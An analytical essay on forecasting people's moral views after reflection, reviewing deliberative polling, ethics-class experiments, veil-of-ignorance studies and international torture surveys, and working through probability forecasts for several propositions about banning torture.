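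Moral argument theory comes closest to forecasting what people would endorse after reflection, because it predicts change from the arguments people hear. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty that persuade people in passing might persuade them more thoroughly after months of study, but the theory doesn't establish this. In its model, conservatives come to accept gay marriage because they meet more and more people who support it, not because they discover better reasons. Someone with time to think might resist that pressure, or find the arguments from loyalty and authority stronger than they first appeared. To find out, researchers have to give people the time and the arguments, and record their views before and after.

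## What is known about how reflection changes moral views

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had good information and time to discuss it. Organisers survey a random sample, bring the participants together for a few days of discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. A control group answers both surveys without attending, so researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from that of other events between the surveys.

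### A weekend of deliberation

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants received arguments, checked by experts with opposing views, for and against 47 policy proposals. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Before and after the weekend, they rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in a confidential questionnaire. Another 844 people formed the control group.

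Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals. By the end of the weekend, their average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees, for instance, fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The control group's views hardly changed.

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
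| Keep protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Give aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America | 7.45 → 7.19 | 3.77 → 4.73 | 3.68 → 2.46 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

After deliberation, Democrats and Republicans both moved left on the first two proposals, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. On the economy, participants moved to the right. Large differences remained, and the parties came no closer on the Green New Deal, a plan for investment in infrastructure and renewable energy.

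It is hard to tell how much of this was moral change. Someone who learns that the country admits fewer refugees than she thought can change her answer without changing her values. But information alone doesn't seem to be enough to change people's opinions. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received information but had no discussion changed their opinions little or not at all.

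Most of the change didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend, and combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one score (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). The participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and the remaining change disappeared when the researchers compared it with the control group's. Yet shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by only 3.8 points in the control group. The weekend may have affected people's votes for longer than their views on the policies. The researchers attribute the difference to the participants' greater engagement with politics.

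Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't undermine deliberative polls as public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. The reversal matters more for a value forecast, because endorsement means an attitude people keep. The participants went home in the middle of a bitter campaign, to their usual news sources and friends. Under Ghenis's conditions, with good information and no manipulation, they might have kept their new views. But those views may instead have depended on the people around them in Dallas, in which case they were never settled. We can't tell from the follow-up survey which explanation is right.

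### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested the effect of moral argument more directly. They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, between classes on eating meat and classes on charitable giving. The first group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film on the subject at home. About a week later, 43 per cent of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charitable giving group.

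The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude small snacks. The share of these that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent after the classes on meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. The effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks. Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted that the classes would have no detectable effect on purchases, while his two co-authors had predicted an effect. Changed beliefs may not fully explain the drop, since students' opinions about meat correlated only weakly with what they bought (−0.13).

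The study was not fully randomised, because the researchers managed near-random assignment for most students in the spring but not in the autumn. All the teaching assistants who taught the classes on meat were also vegetarians. The same researchers therefore ran a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), with 730 students and with teaching assistants whose diets varied. Among students who answered questionnaires before and after the class, agreement rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Half the classes began with a film showing factory farms, but opinion changed about as much in the classes without it. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, though this figure is less certain because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students. The pandemic stopped them from checking whether the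 effect lasted a year.

A similar experiment suggests that the effect might not have lasted. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that Jalil and colleagues studied 215 economics students, about half of whom had a class on how meat affects health and the climate. Among those who had the class, the share of purchases containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

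None of these classes was an open-ended inquiry. The philosophy students read only the case against factory-farmed meat, although their teachers raised objections in the discussion. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they expected any change to go in one direction. The students in the charity classes read an article by Peter Singer against spending money on luxuries, but afterwards they were *less* inclined to say they would avoid luxuries than students who hadn't read it. Forecasters may therefore be wrong about the direction in which people's views will change, even when they know which argument people will hear.

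### The veil of ignorance and other exercises

Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on the effect of this reasoning, with more than 6,000 participants. In one dilemma, a doctor can save several patients by sacrificing one. Participants first said what they would want the doctor to do if they didn't know which patient they would be. They then judged an ordinary version of the dilemma.

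Huang and colleagues found that people who had done the exercise were more likely to favour the greater good than people who hadn't. This held in a philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. They ruled out some other explanations, such as that the exercise merely made people think about probabilities.

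The exercise can also counteract self-interest. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the pandemic to imagine not knowing whether they were young or old, and then to say how hospitals should allocate scarce ventilators. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, the exercise made people more willing to save younger patients. Older participants, who otherwise opposed giving priority to the young, favoured it after the exercise. The experiments measured judgements soon after the exercise, so they don't show whether the new judgements would last.

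Other ways of encouraging reflection have had different effects. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as the rule against killing, but no more sensitive to consequences. Paxton and colleagues found in 2012 that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after solving puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this result, both of which failed.

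These differences could affect a forecast about torture. Suppose the police could save five hostages by torturing one prisoner. Someone behind a veil of ignorance imagines that she is equally likely to be any of the six people. Her five in six chance of being a hostage might make her more willing to allow torture. Thinking about her reasons might instead remind her of the rule against torture and make her less willing. Both are reasonable ways to reflect, so a forecaster has to say which one the participants will do.

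### Order effects

An order effect occurs when people answer the same questions differently depending on which they hear first. Most people object to pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five others, but accept diverting the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person. If they consider the push first, they are more likely to object to diverting the trolley as well.

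In 2012, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment on whether philosophical training protects people from order effects. Professional philosophers were about as susceptible as other people. The order of the cases also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second experiment, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the order effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues did no better than the rest.

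The way researchers ask a question can matter as much as the order. *Moral Preference Reversals* (2024), a series of psychology experiments, found that people's moral judgements could reverse when they expressed them through a different task. This supports the view that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot instead of reporting one they already had.

If the way people reflect changes what they conclude, the question of what they would endorse after reflection may have no single answer. Suppose everyone in a two-week programme hears from survivors of torture and from parents whose children died in a bombing. Half hear from the survivors first, and 80 per cent of them reject torture, compared with only 60 per cent of those who hear from the parents first. A forecaster could report the average, 70 per cent, but this is correct only for a programme that assigns half the participants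 to each order.

Early differences could also grow. The first few cases people consider may affect which principles they adopt, as happened with the philosophers. If people then revise their other judgements to fit those principles, as in reflective equilibrium, the order of the cases could affect what they think of every later case.

However, the philosophers spent only minutes judging puzzles on which many people feel torn. The order of cases would probably make much less difference to whether they thought it wrong to torture someone for fun. A long programme could measure whether order effects fade by comparing two groups that see the cases in different orders. If the groups were 20 points apart after two weeks and 2 points apart after six months, the order would hardly matter to a forecast of the final result. If they were still 20 points apart after six months, the forecaster would need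 to give a separate forecast for each order.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Long programmes are expensive, so it would help if forecasters could predict considered judgements from quick ones. Owain Evans and colleagues tried this in 2018. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, who answered first quickly and then after more time to think. They aimed to train a computer program on many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then have it predict the remaining slow ones.

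The questions were factual rather than moral. Some were about rough numerical estimates and others were about whether politicians' statements were true, so the researchers often knew the right answer. Evans and colleagues acknowledged serious limitations in their data and published the work partly to help others avoid their mistakes.

Ghenis and others have since tested language models on ordinary survey answers. Researchers could use deliberative polls to test whether a model can also predict the answers people give after deliberating. They could give the model each participant's answers from before the event, ask it to predict the answers afterwards, and compare its errors with those of a forecast that nobody changes their mind. They would need a new event, because the Dallas results may be in the model's training data.

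### Whether people would converge

Even if everyone's views eventually settled, different people might settle on different ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether most people with power would come to agree on what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They imagine favourable conditions, in which advanced AI has made everyone much richer and can help people think through moral questions.

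There are reasons to expect moral views to converge somewhat after reflection. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. Better information could resolve disputes that are really about facts, such as what would likely happen if euthanasia were legalised. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have also improved over the last few centuries, and similar values have spread to many countries.

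MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement would survive much longer reflection. People may agree about health because it is useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one person thinks pleasure is all that matters in a life, while another thinks it is getting what you want. Today they would both build hospitals. But if they could create any kind of life they liked, the first might choose permanent bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor life.

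Some existing moral agreement comes from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense federal pressure, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People may also agree partly because they haven't thought very much. Small differences between their views could grow with more reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

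Their main argument is meant to work whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may find the truth so alien that they ignore it, or avoid learning it in case it is too demanding. If there aren't, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would reach exactly the same views. Even two people who both became utilitarians would have to agree about which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has had yet. People might also reflect in different ways, and if Carlsmith is right, no single way is correct.

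The comparison with walkers assumes much of what it is supposed to show. Walkers will drift apart if they set off in random directions, but they may meet at the top if they all head uphill. A moral realist could say that good arguments lead people toward the same views, much as the slope leads walkers to the top. An antirealist could say that sympathy and other feelings common to nearly all humans have a similar effect, at least on questions about cruelty.

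Experiments suggest that reflection can bring people's moral views closer together or push them further apart. In Dallas, deliberation brought the parties closer together on most of the divisive proposals. But *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, a project page from the Swiss university UniDistance, describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers asked some participants to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. This made their behaviour less selfish but their judgements of what was fair more polarised, and learning what others had chosen did not reduce the polarisation. This could happen if, for example, one person thinks everyone should get an equal share of some money and another thinks the hardest worker should get the most. If neither gives it much thought, both may just take what they can, and they start to disagree when they ask themselves what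 would be fair.

Everyday discussion may not bring people's moral views closer together either. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* found that liberals who often discuss politics hold more liberal moral views than liberals who rarely do, but found little such difference among conservatives. This is only a correlation, and people with strong views may simply talk about politics more.

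MacAskill and Moorhouse also need much more agreement than most value forecasters do, because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. Even a small disagreement about values could therefore lose much of that potential. But two people can disagree about which experiences are best and still both reject torture. Forethought allows that people with rival views might agree on which improvements to the world should come first, and ending torture would probably rank high for most people. So the essay gives strong reasons to doubt that everyone would agree about the best possible future, but much weaker reasons to doubt that most people would reject torture.

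The essay is more directly relevant to Ghenis's expectation that abundance would change what people value. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people might spend more on others once they had nearly everything they wanted for themselves, but the behaviour of today's rich gives little reason to expect this. They estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that.

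### From a weekend to a century

The students in Riverside discussed meat for 50 minutes. The voters in Dallas covered five subjects in one weekend, so they probably spent only a few hours on each. Researchers followed the voters for more than a year afterwards, but the voters had gone back to their ordinary lives, so this was not a study of a year of reflection.

These studies are still useful to forecasters because they show that a few hours of argument can change opinion by 10 or 20 points, and occasionally by 30. A survey of people who haven't thought about a question may therefore be a poor guide to what they would conclude if they did. But the studies can't show where opinion would end up. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell by 31 points, or about half, in one weekend, but that doesn't show that it would fall any further in a second.

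Professional ethicists may be the closest thing we have to people who have reflected on morality for decades. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it about as often. In a series of studies, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust also found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on many measures, including giving to charity and stealing library books. Drawing conclusions about humanity from this would be risky, because ethicists chose their career and may have thought differently about morality before they started. They also reflected in a world with the scarcity and social pressure that Ghenis wants to remove.

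Comparing programmes of different lengths would provide better evidence. Suppose researchers randomly assigned people to study torture for a week, a month or six months, and 65, 72 and 74 per cent of them, respectively, rejected it at the end. Opinion would seem to be levelling off, and a forecaster could reasonably expect about 75 per cent to reject it after a year-long programme. Such programmes may become cheaper if online discussion works as well as meeting in person. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the same effects.

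Even this would be weak evidence about a century of reflection. Opinion could level off because people had heard all the familiar arguments, and then change again when somebody thought of a new one. A forecaster who gave a range of 70 to 80 per cent for the year-long programme should therefore give a much wider range for the century.

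## A worked forecast of attitudes to torture

The forecast that humanity would reject torture covers at least three propositions, and people could vote differently on each:

- Cruelty: It is wrong to torture someone for the sake of it.
- General ban: Governments should ban the torture of prisoners for information, though they might allow rare exceptions.
- Strict ban: The law should forbid torture for information in every case, even if the prisoner knows where a bomb is.

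A prison governor might sack a guard who burned prisoners for fun and still want the power to torture prisoners for information. Her successor might support a general ban but want a judge to be able to lift it in an emergency. We can't infer what either governor would vote for from a single probability that people would "reject torture".

### Two philosophers on exceptions

In *A Defense of Torture* (2005), Fritz Allhoff argues that torture is sometimes required, not just permissible. In his main example, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a public place. They are certain that he knows how to defuse it, that he will tell them only if they torture him, and that nothing else can save the people nearby.

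Allhoff's argument relies on a method he calls separation of cases. If one of several moral theories must be right, and they all permit torture in the ticking-bomb case, then torture is permissible in that case, and nobody has to work out which theory is right. Utilitarians can permit it because it prevents far more suffering than it causes. People who think morality is about rights can permit it if they want to minimize violations of rights. Allhoff expects followers of Kant to refuse, and he replies that a theory isn't plausible if it can't accommodate our intuition about the bomb.

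This reply weakens the argument. The method was supposed to work whichever theory is right, but Allhoff rules out one theory because it rejects his conclusion. His case then depends mostly on the intuition about the bomb, which he assumes nearly everyone shares.

Jeff McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, shares the intuition but wants a strict ban. He rejects moral absolutism, the view that torture is wrong whatever the alternative. If the only way to stop a man from torturing a child is to torture the man, an absolutist has to let the child suffer, even if the child would suffer more than the man. Absolutists also have to say how much pain counts as torture and explain why inflicting slightly less can be justified while inflicting slightly more never can.

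McMahan thinks the terrorist has made himself liable to torture by planting the bomb and refusing to say where it is, so torturing him wouldn't wrong him. The terrorist's small child has done neither, so torturing the child could be justified only as a way to prevent a vastly greater evil, even if it would make the terrorist talk sooner.

But McMahan thinks these arguments hardly matter in practice. Real interrogators may have the wrong man, or a man who knows nothing, or one who will say anything to stop the pain. Officials would judge their own cases, and powerful states would protect their torturers. Cruel governments would exploit even a narrow legal permission. He concludes that national and international law must ban torture without exception. He compares such a ban to gun control, which will occasionally leave someone defenceless against an armed criminal but can still make people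 safer overall.

Some philosophers and lawyers do hold the absolutist view. McMahan is replying to one of them, Ben Juratowitch, who wrote "Torture is Always Wrong". The two would answer differently if a survey asked whether torture is always wrong, although McMahan would vote for the strict legal ban. A forecaster therefore has to say whether her question is about morality or the law.

McMahan's support for the strict ban also depends on present conditions. He says that if we could expect everyone to obey the law on torture, the law should permit torture in the rare cases where it would be justified. Ghenis wants to forecast what people would think in a world with much better institutions. In such a world McMahan's main reason for a strict ban might disappear, though there might also be fewer terrorists.

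### What surveys have found

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked about torture in several international surveys. Its *People on War* (2016) reports a survey of 17,762 people in 16 countries, ten of them affected by war. Ipsos' *Millennials on War* (2019) reports a later ICRC survey of 16,288 people aged 20 to 35, which seems to be the most recent large international survey on the subject. Amnesty International's *Attitudes to Torture* (2014) reports interviews with 21,221 people in 2013 and 2014. *World Publics Reject Torture* (2008) reports an earlier poll of 19,063 people by the research project WorldPublicOpinion.org.

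| Survey | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPublicOpinion.org, 2008, 19 nations | Keep clear rules against all torture, or allow "some degree of torture" of terrorists to save innocent lives? | 57% no exceptions, 35% exception for terrorists, 9% allow torture generally |
| Amnesty International, 2013–14, 21 countries | "Clear rules against torture are crucial because any use of torture is immoral" and would weaken human rights | 82% agree |
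| Amnesty International, same survey | "Torture is sometimes necessary and acceptable to gain information that may protect the public" | 36% agree |
| ICRC, 2016, 16 countries | "Can a captured enemy combatant be tortured to obtain important military information?" | 36% yes, 48% no, 16% don't know or refused |
| Ipsos for the ICRC, 2019, 16 countries, ages 20–35 | Is torturing captured enemy combatants "acceptable under some circumstances, or is it never acceptable"? | 41% some circumstances, 55% never |

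The 2008 poll comes closest to separating the general ban from the strict one. About nine in ten people opposed letting governments torture in general, but only 57 per cent opposed an exception for terrorists. These results don't refute Allhoff's claim about the bomb. The question was what governments should be allowed to do when torture "may" produce information, so someone could agree with him about the bomb and still choose the strict rule.

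People's answers were not always consistent. In Amnesty's survey, 82 per cent agreed that there should be "clear rules" against torture because any use of it is immoral, and 36 per cent agreed that torture is sometimes acceptable. Since these add up to 118 per cent, at least 18 per cent agreed with both. They may have liked "clear rules" without thinking about the rest of the statement. The statement also joins a legal rule to a moral reason. McMahan would be unsure how to answer it, because he supports the rule but doesn't think every use of torture is immoral.

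The ICRC also asked whether torture is "wrong or just part of war", and 66 per cent said wrong. In Nigeria, 61 per cent called it wrong, but 70 per cent said a captured combatant can be tortured for information, so at least 31 per cent said both. Among Palestinians, by contrast, 53 per cent said a combatant can't be tortured, but only 35 per cent called torture wrong. Some people may think torture is a necessary evil. Others may have taken "can" to refer to what the law allows or what happens in wars.

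Wording may also explain a large difference between two surveys in China. In Amnesty's survey, 74 per cent of Chinese respondents said torture is sometimes necessary and acceptable to protect the public, but in the ICRC's survey two years later, only 15 per cent said a captured combatant can be tortured. The ICRC's sample was online and urban, which might account for some of the gap. A forecaster who predicted Chinese opinion without specifying the survey question could be wrong by nearly 60 points.

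### What treaty membership shows

The United Nations Convention against Torture came into force in 1987 and bans torture in all circumstances. The encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention Against Torture* lists 174 member states as of April 2024. Nearly every government has therefore promised not to torture, which suggests that few want to defend torture openly.

Ratifying the Convention against Torture is much weaker evidence that people endorse the ban, because governments have other reasons to join. According to *Ratification / Accession*, a guide from the Convention against Torture Initiative (CTI), states that join before a United Nations review of their human rights record can expect praise for it, and some have promised to ratify human rights treaties while campaigning for a seat on the Human Rights Council. Staying out isn't good evidence of support for torture either. In CTI's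 experience, the few remaining states mostly lack money, staff or knowledge of the treaty, though CTI has reason to describe them tactfully because it is trying to persuade them to join.

Many members of the treaty also break their promise. GlobeScan's 2014 press release, *Amnesty International has reported on torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries*, covers the previous five years. Even if the 141 included every country outside the treaty, about a hundred must have been members.

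Many citizens don't know that their country has ratified the ban on torture. When the ICRC told people who accepted torture that theirs had, 37 per cent said this changed their opinion. But the answer they chose was worded "Yes, I didn't realize my country had agreed to ban torture", which gave them an easy way to back down.

Ipsos ran a better test in 2019 by telling only half of its respondents about the treaty before asking the question. Of those who were told, 59 per cent said torture is never acceptable, compared with 55 per cent of the rest. The difference was 13 points in Israel and 10 in the United States, but in Colombia those who were told were 9 points less likely to say "never". So telling people about the treaty seems to persuade a few of them, but most people's opinions don't depend on it.

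### Whether acceptance has risen

The ICRC found that the share of respondents who accepted torturing a captured combatant for information rose from 28 per cent in 1999 to 36 per cent in 2016, while the share who opposed it fell from 66 to 48 per cent. More than half of that fall was matched by a rise in "don't know" answers and refusals.

The two surveys are hard to compare. The 1999 question began "Is it true that a captured enemy combatant cannot be subjected to torture", which sounds like a question about the law, so some people may have given the answer they thought was legally correct. The surveys also covered different countries. The 1999 survey didn't include China, and South Sudan didn't yet exist.

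The 2016 total also depends heavily on how the ICRC weighted the countries. If all 16 countries count equally, acceptance falls from 36 to 29 per cent and opposition rises from 48 to 58 per cent. Acceptance would then be almost the same as the published 1999 figure, though reweighting might change that figure too.

WorldPublicOpinion.org made a closer comparison, using 15 nations that answered the same question in 2006 and 2008. On average, support for an exception for terrorists rose by 6 points and support for the strict rule rose by 2. Both could rise because fewer people were undecided. In India, support for an exception rose from 32 to 59 per cent, but *World Citizens Reject Torture, BBC Global Poll Reveals* reports that only 23 per cent of Indians opposed an exception in 2006. The other 45 per cent chose neither side, so many of the new supporters may have been undecided in 2006.

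The ICRC's *Millennials on War* lists the 41 per cent acceptance of torture found in 2019 among "worrying trends". But that survey covered only people aged 20 to 35, and its countries and question differed from those of the 2016 survey. In 2016 younger people were more likely than older ones to accept torture, so we would expect a higher figure from a younger sample even if nobody had changed their mind.

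Acceptance of torture in emergencies therefore probably rose slightly, though the evidence is poor. None of these surveys is evidence that it fell in the world as a whole.

### When the trend and the reflection forecast disagree

Suppose a forecaster takes the ICRC's figures at face value and extrapolates them in logits, as Strimling and colleagues do. If acceptance of torture keeps rising as it did between 1999 and 2016, it will reach about 49 per cent in 2040 and pass 50 per cent a few years later. If she used the 29 per cent figure for 2016 instead, she would expect hardly any change.

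Even if the first trend continued, it wouldn't show that people would accept torture after reflection. Terrorist attacks may have caused some of the increase. *World Publics Reject Torture* notes that India and Turkey had recently suffered attacks when their support for an exception jumped. In Spain and Britain, which had suffered major attacks before the 2006 poll but none since, support for the strict rule rose by 17 and 10 points. The pattern is only suggestive, because the pollsters noticed it after seeing the results and it doesn't explain why support for an exception also rose by 15 points in Nigeria.

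If it is right, a bombing in 2039 could easily produce a majority for torture in a 2040 survey, even if the same people would reject torture after six months of learning how often interrogators torture the wrong person. Studying the question might instead make people more willing to allow exceptions, as it did Allhoff.

### A forecast for each proposition

The forecasts below are for the six-month programme described earlier, which ends in a secret vote. Each gives the chance that more than half of the participants would support the proposition. People with any view of morality could make these predictions, since they are about how participants would vote.

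| Proposition | Measured | Assumed support before the programme | Chance of a majority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty is wrong | Nothing directly | 97% | 0.99 |
| General ban | 82% support clear rules (2014); about 91% oppose torture in general (2008) | 82% | 0.95 |
| Strict ban | 57% (2008), 48% (2016) and 55% (2019) reject torture for information or in any circumstances | 55% | 0.63 |

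The effect of the programme is also an assumption. Much shorter exercises have moved opinion on other questions by 10 points or more, but nobody has tried a six-month programme on torture. These forecasts assume that the change in opinion has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so the programme is equally likely to move opinion in either direction and has about a two in three chance of moving it by less than 15 points.

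The strict ban would lose its majority if support fell by at least 5 points, a third of a standard deviation. The chance of that is 0.37, so the chance that the ban keeps its majority is 0.63. This forecast depends heavily on the starting figure, since it would be 0.5 if support began at 50 per cent and 0.75 if it began at 60. We can't tell from the surveys which starting figure is closest for the whole world. In 2008, for example, 59 per cent of Indians favoured an exception for terrorists, while 66 per cent of Chinese people favoured the strict rule, and the two countries together have about a third of the world's population.

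Support for the general ban would have to fall by 32 points, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.98 that it wouldn't fall that far. I would lower this to 0.95 because the surveys are old and many people agreed with statements that contradict each other. None of the surveys asked whether torturing someone for fun is wrong, so the 97 per cent for that claim is a guess. My forecast for it is 0.99 because there is a small chance that something goes badly wrong with the programme or that people are crueller than they seem.

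### Averaging over kinds of reflection

These forecasts assume one kind of reflection. A forecaster who isn't sure it is the right kind could make a forecast for each of several kinds and take a weighted average. The table does this for the general ban. The 0.95 comes from the forecast above, and the other numbers are invented to show the method.

| Kind of reflection | Weight | Chance that most people support a general ban | Weight × chance |
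|---|---|---|---|
| The six-month programme | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| A century of reflection without scarcity | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Veil-of-ignorance exercises about saving hostages by torturing one prisoner | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.82 |

The century gets a lower probability than the six months because it leaves more time for someone to think of a new argument for torture. The veil-of-ignorance exercises get the lowest because participants imagine they are more likely to be a hostage than the prisoner. That last probability may be too pessimistic. The ICRC found that 23 per cent of Australians accepted torturing an enemy soldier for information and 21 per cent accepted torturing an Australian one, so imagining the victim on their own side may not change many people's answers.

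The result, 0.82, is the chance that most people would support a ban, not the share who would. It would be the probability of a real event if someone chose the kind of reflection by lottery, with a 60 per cent chance of picking the six-month programme. Otherwise the weights express how much the forecaster thinks each kind of reflection should count. Someone who trusted the veil of ignorance more might use weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and get 0.60 from the same three predictions. No survey could show whose weights were right, so the forecaster should publish the three predictions along with the average.

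### A question for a future survey

A pollster could test part of the strict-ban forecast with the following proxy question:

*By the end of 2030, will a survey of at least 1,000 adults in each of at least ten countries find that reading about both sides makes people more opposed to torture? Half of the respondents, chosen at random, must first read a two-page briefing with the best arguments for and against exceptions. The answer is yes if the share who say that torturing captured enemy combatants is "never acceptable" is at least 2 percentage points higher in that half.*

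A terrorist attack shortly before the survey would affect both halves, so it would distort this comparison less than it would distort a simple count of opinion. The treaty information in 2019 shifted opinion by 4 points, but it favoured one side, whereas this briefing would include the ticking bomb. I give "yes" a probability of 0.5. A "yes" would raise the strict-ban forecast from 0.63 to 0.71, and a "no" would lower it to 0.55. If nobody runs such a survey by the deadline, the question is void.

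### What would change the forecasts

Surveying people directly about cruelty would help most with that forecast. If 99 per cent of people in many countries said that torturing someone for fun is wrong, little doubt would remain. We should lower the forecast probability if many people made an exception for those they hate, such as child murderers or members of a rival ethnic group.

The forecast for the general ban should rise if new surveys found large majorities for it in countries where many people accept torture in emergencies, such as India and Nigeria. It should fall if participants in a long programme came to believe that torture regularly produces life-saving information and that governments can be trusted to use torture.

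The most useful evidence on the strict ban would be a deliberative poll in which people debated the ticking-bomb case and the abuse of legal permission to torture. Evidence that wealth and democracy make people less willing to accept torture would also raise the forecast for a world like the one Ghenis describes. *Torture and Social Modernization* (Miller, 2010) found larger majorities against torture in countries with high incomes, established democracy and little repression. But these are only correlations, and there are exceptions. In 2016, 46 per cent of Americans said a captured combatant can be tortured for information, compared with 20 per cent of Syrians living in Lebanon.

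A real ticking-bomb case would lower the forecast for a strict ban. McMahan wrote in 2008 that he knew of no actual case of torture justified by stakes high enough to permit torturing an innocent person. If torture undeniably saved a city, many participants would find it harder to vote for a law that would have forbidden it. The forecast should also fall if some country had allowed torture under strict judicial control for decades without its police ever abusing the power.

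## What a forecast can and cannot justify

Suppose the six-month programme ends and 90 per cent of the participants vote to reject torture. By Hume's argument, it doesn't follow that torture is wrong or that governments ought to ban it, because the result only describes how people voted. Gabriel (2020) makes the same point about AI systems that learn values by observing people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, he argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, since people could be mistaken.

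Drawing a moral conclusion from what people would endorse after reflection requires a bridge principle, which better forecasting can't establish. The principle might be that careful reflection tends to lead people to the moral truth, that for something to be right is simply for it to be endorsed after ideal reflection, or that a fair society should take account of what its members would endorse.

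### Reflection as evidence of moral truth

Suppose someone has no idea whether torture is wrong, and gives it a probability of 0.5. If torture is wrong, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that most people would reject it after reflection. If it isn't wrong, she puts the chance at 0.6, because people might still reject it out of squeamishness. The programme then runs, and most participants do reject torture. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new probability:

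P(wrong, given rejection) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

Her probability that torture is wrong rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, because she thought people would probably reject torture even if it wasn't wrong. A vote *for* torture would have changed her probability more, lowering it to 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, because she gave that result a 0.1 chance if torture is wrong and a 0.4 chance if it isn't.

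A forecast of the vote is weaker evidence than the vote itself. By her own figures, the chance of rejection was already 0.75. If a forecaster with a good record persuades her to raise it to 0.9, her probability that torture is wrong becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, assuming the forecaster's evidence changes her view of torture only by changing how she expects the vote to go. People who already feel sure would learn even less, since an actual vote to reject torture would raise a probability of 0.99 only to 0.993. Forecasts are therefore most useful as moral evidence on questions that divide thoughtful people, such as how much insects matter, but those may also be the hardest questions to forecast.

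The 0.9 and the 0.6 are also hard to defend. To estimate how reliable reflection is, researchers would need a set of moral questions with known answers and a record of how often people got them right after reflecting. Owain Evans and colleagues could check slow judgements against the facts because many of their questions were factual, but ethics has no independent list of correct answers. People came to reject slavery after generations of argument, but our confidence that slavery is wrong comes partly from those same arguments, so the example isn't independent evidence that reflection is reliable.

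Someone who agrees with Michael Ruse that evolution has conditioned our moral beliefs might think there is a 0.9 probability that people would reject torture, whether or not it is wrong. To someone who thinks this, their rejection of it is no evidence that torture is wrong.

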